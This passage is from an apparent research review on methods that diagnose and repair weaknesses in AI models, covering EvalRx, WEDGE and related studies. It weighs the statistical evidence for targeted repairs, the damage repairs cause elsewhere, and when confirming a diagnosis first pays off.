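The system chooses the candidate that performs best on the exploration cases, freezes it, and compares it with the unchanged model on the sealed cases. Under the formal rule, it accepts the repair only if the diagnosis is supported, the gain on the target exceeds a set minimum, any loss elsewhere stays within a set limit, and the tier is permitted. Otherwise it keeps the old version.

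With Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, accuracy improved in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task for language, 10 of 12 for images and 6 of 8 for audio. The average gain was 4.7 points for language and 7.6 for images. Gains varied greatly by task. The image models gained 10.8 points on ChartQA but only 1.6 on Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning. With a Gemini model as the coding agent, 12 of the 16 language combinations improved, by 5.1 points on average. Across three sizes of Gemma 4, the average gains were 7.9, 16.5 and 14.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

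These averages are probably somewhat too high. The acceptance rule keeps the old model when a repair does badly on the sealed cases, so that repair counts as no change rather than a loss. Suppose a useless repair changes 20 of 128 results at random. If EvalRx accepted every repair that raised the score at all, such repairs would show an average gain of 1.4 points. Requiring a larger gain before accepting a repair reduces this bias, and measuring the gains on a second sealed set would remove it.

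Liu and colleagues describe three repairs in detail. The p-values here come from McNemar's exact test on their counts.

| Task | Diagnosis | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixed | Broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Supported | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | 0.00000002 |
| Word sorting | Supported | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | 0.0015 |
| MMAU (audio questions) | None supported | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | 0.0005 |

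On ChartQA, EvalRx took 26 measurements and tested nine, of which one remained significant after correction. It led to two supported hypotheses, about calculation errors and inconsistency across datasets. The repair was an L2 procedure in which the model transcribes the chart, then refines its reading with a zoomed view.

On MMAU, tests of two hypotheses were inconclusive, and the third hypothesis, that the model relied on its expectations about language instead of the sound, was refuted. EvalRx still used the two unconfirmed hypotheses to build a procedure in which the model checks its answer before committing to it, and accuracy rose by 17 points. The formal rule would have excluded this repair because no diagnosis was supported. Liu and colleagues report it as an "empirical repair" whose mechanism is unknown.

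The difference between the 30-point and 17-point gains doesn't establish that a supported diagnosis produces a better repair. The word-sorting repair had three supported hypotheses and gained less than the MMAU repair, and the tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The MMAU result does show that a repair can work without a confirmed diagnosis. It also shows why the unrepaired model must be run on the same cases as the repaired one. In another of the paper's MMAU tests, the same unrepaired model scored 36.3%, and comparing with that score would have inflated the gain to 24 points.

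"Supported" is also a weaker verdict than "confirmed", because EvalRx tested these diagnoses on the same exploration cases that had suggested them. Liu and colleagues explain that a separate validation set would contain few examples of each kind of failure. In pilot runs with held-out cases, too few diagnoses met the required level of evidence to guide the repairs. Liu and colleagues also used the exploration cases to choose among candidate repairs, because rankings on a small validation set would be mostly noise. They acknowledge that this may favour repairs tailored to the cases already examined, and would prefer to use held-out cases if they had more data.

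For ChartQA, the reuse probably did little harm to the statistical evidence. The surviving measurement had a p-value of about 1 in a million, which would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 26 measurements. But no new test checked the link between that measurement and the proposed mechanism. A successful repair isn't such a test, because transcribing a chart and zooming in could help a model that misreads charts for any of many reasons.

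### WEDGE: training a robot on its weak spots

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares repairs aimed at a diagnosed weakness with other repairs of the same size. Its system, WEDGE, improves agents that search simulated houses for an object. WEDGE gives a language model 15 successful and 15 failed searches, each described by measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the route. The model proposes five features that might explain the failures, each written as a short program.

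WEDGE computes each feature for the whole diagnostic set of searches and keeps the feature if it passes four checks:

1. The feature can be calculated for at least 95% of searches, and it varies.
2. Its correlation with every feature already kept is below 0.85.
3. The success rates in the top and bottom thirds of its values differ by at least 10 points, with p < 0.05. The gap must also have the same direction, and be at least 5 points, in a random 30% of the searches.
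4. It improves a prediction of success by at least 0.01 in ROC AUC.

The system then takes the feature with the largest gap and builds training environments in the range where the agent does badly. It runs the agent five times in each and keeps the environments where the agent succeeds two or three times, so training is neither too easy nor too hard.

The "random" control used randomly chosen training experience, and the "hard" control used experience chosen based on the agent's failures, without any diagnosis. Each had as many environments, trajectories or examples as WEDGE's first round. The table shows success rates on the test searches. The standard errors are probably too large because they were calculated as if the compared runs were unrelated.

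| Agent | Diagnosed weakness | Before | Random | Hard | WEDGE | Lead over hard (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Target visible from few places | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 3.0 (1.3) |
| Uni-NaVid | Target out of sight for most of the route | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 1.4 (2.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Target out of sight for most of the route | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 1.9 (4.0) |

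WEDGE also outperformed the hard control on HM3D, a set of scans of real buildings, by 2.4 points for Uni-NaVid and 2.6 for Gemini. All five differences favor WEDGE, but only the DD-PPO difference is more than two standard errors from zero. A second round raised the three success rates in the table to 85.6%, 55.7% and 44.3%, but the controls had only one round. The Gemini result is the least certain because Gemini's "training" was a single worked example added to the prompt, and another example from the same group might have worked better or worse.

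The gains occurred where the diagnosis predicted. Gemini improved by 7 points on searches where the target stayed out of sight for most of the route, and hardly at all on the others. But WEDGE both targets a weakness and selects environments of medium difficulty, while the controls do neither. DD-PPO reached 84.4% when trained on all 4,215 environments that matched its weakness, and 85.4% when trained on only the 668 of medium difficulty. A control with 668 medium-difficulty environments chosen without regard to the weakness would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

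WEDGE's screening reuses cases. The 30% of searches in its third check come from the same diagnostic set that supplied the language model's examples and the p-value. Suppose the set has 300 searches, half of them successful, and a feature with no real effect just reaches p < 0.05. The feature would pass the third check about 80% of the time, compared with about 35% on 90 fresh searches, because the searches in the check also helped it reach significance.

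Zhang and colleagues also do not correct for the number of features. Discovery took about ten calls to the language model for each agent, with five features per call, so each agent could have up to 50 candidates. If none of the 50 had a real effect, two or three would still reach p < 0.05 on average. The 10-point minimum would remove most of these false positives in a large diagnostic set, but not in a small one.

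For the weaknesses that WEDGE used, the gaps were 28 to 38 points. With 100 searches in each third, even the smallest gap would be four standard errors from zero and would remain significant after a correction for 50 features. The gaps are therefore unlikely to be pure chance, although choosing the largest one exaggerates its size. They are only associations, and long routes out of sight may be more common in large houses or when targets are distant.

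### Targeted data or simply more data?

In *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021) also compared targeted with untargeted data. They trained a model to estimate wealth from satellite images, leaving four of 23 countries out of the training data. They searched one test set for a region of similar images with unusually large errors. They then retrained the model with extra data from that region, with the same amount of random data, or with data resembling the individual cases that had the largest errors. They measured the results on a second, independent test set.

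| Extra training data | Average squared error, all countries | Average squared error, omitted countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.333 |
| Random | 0.227 | 0.323 |
| Similar to the hardest cases | 0.226 | 0.323 |
| From the weak region | 0.216 | 0.303 |

These figures are for regions of up to 10% of the data, averaged over ten trials. Across all countries, random data produced about three quarters as much improvement as targeted data. A developer who compared the targeted repair only with the original model would have mistaken the benefit of having more data for a benefit of the diagnosis. In the omitted countries, random data produced only a third as much improvement as targeted data, so targeting helped most where the model was weak. On a second task, predicting ratings from Amazon reviews, targeted data beat random data by only 0.1 to 0.2 points of overall accuracy.

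*HiBug2* found the same pattern with image models. New data from the weakest regions improved the models more than random data did, when tested on cases that weren't used to find those regions.

Ali and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to confirm first. In their simplified model, *n* cases have random errors with standard deviation *σ*, and an unknown region of *k* cases has an extra error *μ*. The number *d* measures how flexible the search for regions is. Apart from constant factors, correcting the region that the search finds improves the model only if

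*μ* > *σ* × sqrt(*d* × log(*n*/*k*)/*k*)

Detecting a weak region reliably requires the same condition as repairing it, so if a weakness is too faint to detect with the available data, a repair based on those data will mostly fit noise. This argument covers only repairs that correct the errors in one region by a constant amount. Other changes, such as rewording a prompt, may help even if nobody can say which cases needed them.

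### Damage to other regions

A repair can lower performance on cases that the model used to handle well. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested software that flags suspicious answers to school maths problems and has the model try again. Let *R* be the share of wrong flagged answers that the retry corrects, and *D* the share of correct flagged answers that it spoils. If a share *π* of the flagged answers are really wrong, retrying them helps only if

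*π* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

The software flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers (*R* = 12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones (*D* = 74.6%), so the required share was 85.9%. The net gain was eight questions out of 1,319 (p = 0.50). Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 questions, because retries rarely corrected a wrong answer. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is old and weak, so these rates may not hold for other models, but the formula still applies.

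If repairing a real weakness removes six failures per thousand cases and repairing an imaginary one adds two, then repairing suspected regions without confirming them first reduces failures on average when more than 2/(6 + 2), or 25%, of the suspicions are true. About half of the guesses that Johnson and colleagues checked were true. Confirmation therefore matters most when unnecessary repairs do a lot of damage or cost a lot.

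Repairs can do considerable damage when nothing checks the diagnosis. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had language models translate problems into formal specifications for a solver. When a model reviewed and rewrote the specifications, it broke 11.8% of those that had been correct. Their system, DRAGO, broke 1.3%. It finds faults with fixed rules and solver runs, and keeps a rewrite only if it leaves fewer of these faults. Because DRAGO changes both the diagnosis and the acceptance rule, this comparison doesn't show which of them reduced the damage.

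Requiring a repair to cause no damage is impractical. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) found that when a repair was not allowed to break any training or test case, it typically fixed none or one. It also notes that a repair can only take known cases into account, so avoiding damage on unseen data is inherently difficult. A developer therefore has to choose how much damage to accept in each region and check that the repair stays within that limit.

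This check is a non-inferiority test, and it needs far fewer cases when both versions of the model are run on the same ones. If the repair changes 5% of a region's results, half for better and half for worse, ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points with 80% power takes about 124 cases. Using a separate sample for each version would take about 790 cases per version, assuming an error rate of 20%.

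Approving the repair for all 39 other regions takes more cases, because every region has to pass. With 80% power in each, a harmless repair would almost never pass in all of them. An 80% chance of approval requires about 350 cases per region, or nearly 14,000 in total. A developer who can't test that many can start with the regions most likely to have got worse. *CASPER* (2026) ranks regions for this purpose after a change of prompt or model.

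Small losses can also add up over several repairs. If each version may lose up to 2 points from the previous one, a region could lose 10 points over five repairs without breaking that limit. EvalRx's rule therefore compares each new version with both the original model and the previous version.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares repairs guided by confirmed diagnoses with repairs guided by unconfirmed ones on the same budget. Liu and colleagues list a related experiment as future work, which would compare a search guided by diagnosis with a direct search for repairs on the same computing budget.

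Several studies of debugging agents vary the diagnosis the agents receive. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), five agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 70.9% of software repair tasks with a diagnosis and 48.5% without one. Adding the diagnosis gained 371 solutions and lost 35. But the diagnosis came from the developers' tests, which three of the agents were not given, so part of the gain may come from that extra information.

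In a pilot in *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), agents worked on the same six bugs with a good diagnosis, a poor one or none. They edited the faulty code 39 percentage points more often with a good diagnosis than with none, and 11 points less often with a poor one than with none. This suggests that a poor diagnosis can be worse than none, although six bugs is a very small sample and editing the faulty code doesn't necessarily fix the bug.

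Zhao and colleagues also removed one of the two detectors AgentTether uses to locate the error. The share of failed tasks AgentTether resolved fell from 69% to 46%, barely above the 43% from repetition alone.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system that repairs failed searches for information, fixed some of the cases it had misdiagnosed, but fewer than it fixed among the cases it had diagnosed correctly. This difference is hard to interpret because cases that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

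These studies all vary how accurate or complete the diagnosis is, not whether anyone confirmed it. Ali and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of confirmation. In forecasting COVID-19 cases, they ran their search with and without a penalty that accounts for the many possible regions. With regions of up to a quarter of US counties and a simple average of local models, the forecast error was 0.786 with the penalty and 0.789 without it. With smaller regions or other ways of combining the models, the results were mixed. The stricter search therefore made no consistent difference to the repairs, but they did not test the regions from either search on fresh data before using them.

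The missing experiment could randomly divide one list of suspected weak regions into two groups. Developers would repair every region in the first group straight away. In the second, they would first test each region on fresh cases and repair only those confirmed as weak. Both groups would have the same total budget, including the cases used for confirmation, and gains and losses in every region would be measured on a sealed test set.

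The result would probably depend on the cost of a repair. Suppose a share *π* of the suspicions are true, a confirmation test uses *t* cases and has power *P* and false-positive rate *α*, and a repair costs as much as *C* cases. If there are plenty of suspected regions, confirming first gives more useful repairs for the same budget when

*C* > *t* / [(1 − *π*)(*P* − *α*)]

If half of the suspected weaknesses are real and each test uses 120 cases, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, confirming first saves effort when a repair takes more work than testing 320 cases. Collecting and labelling thousands of snowy photos takes far more work than that, so confirming first would be worthwhile. Rewording a prompt takes far less, so a developer might do better to try the repair at once and compare the result with the unchanged model on fresh cases.
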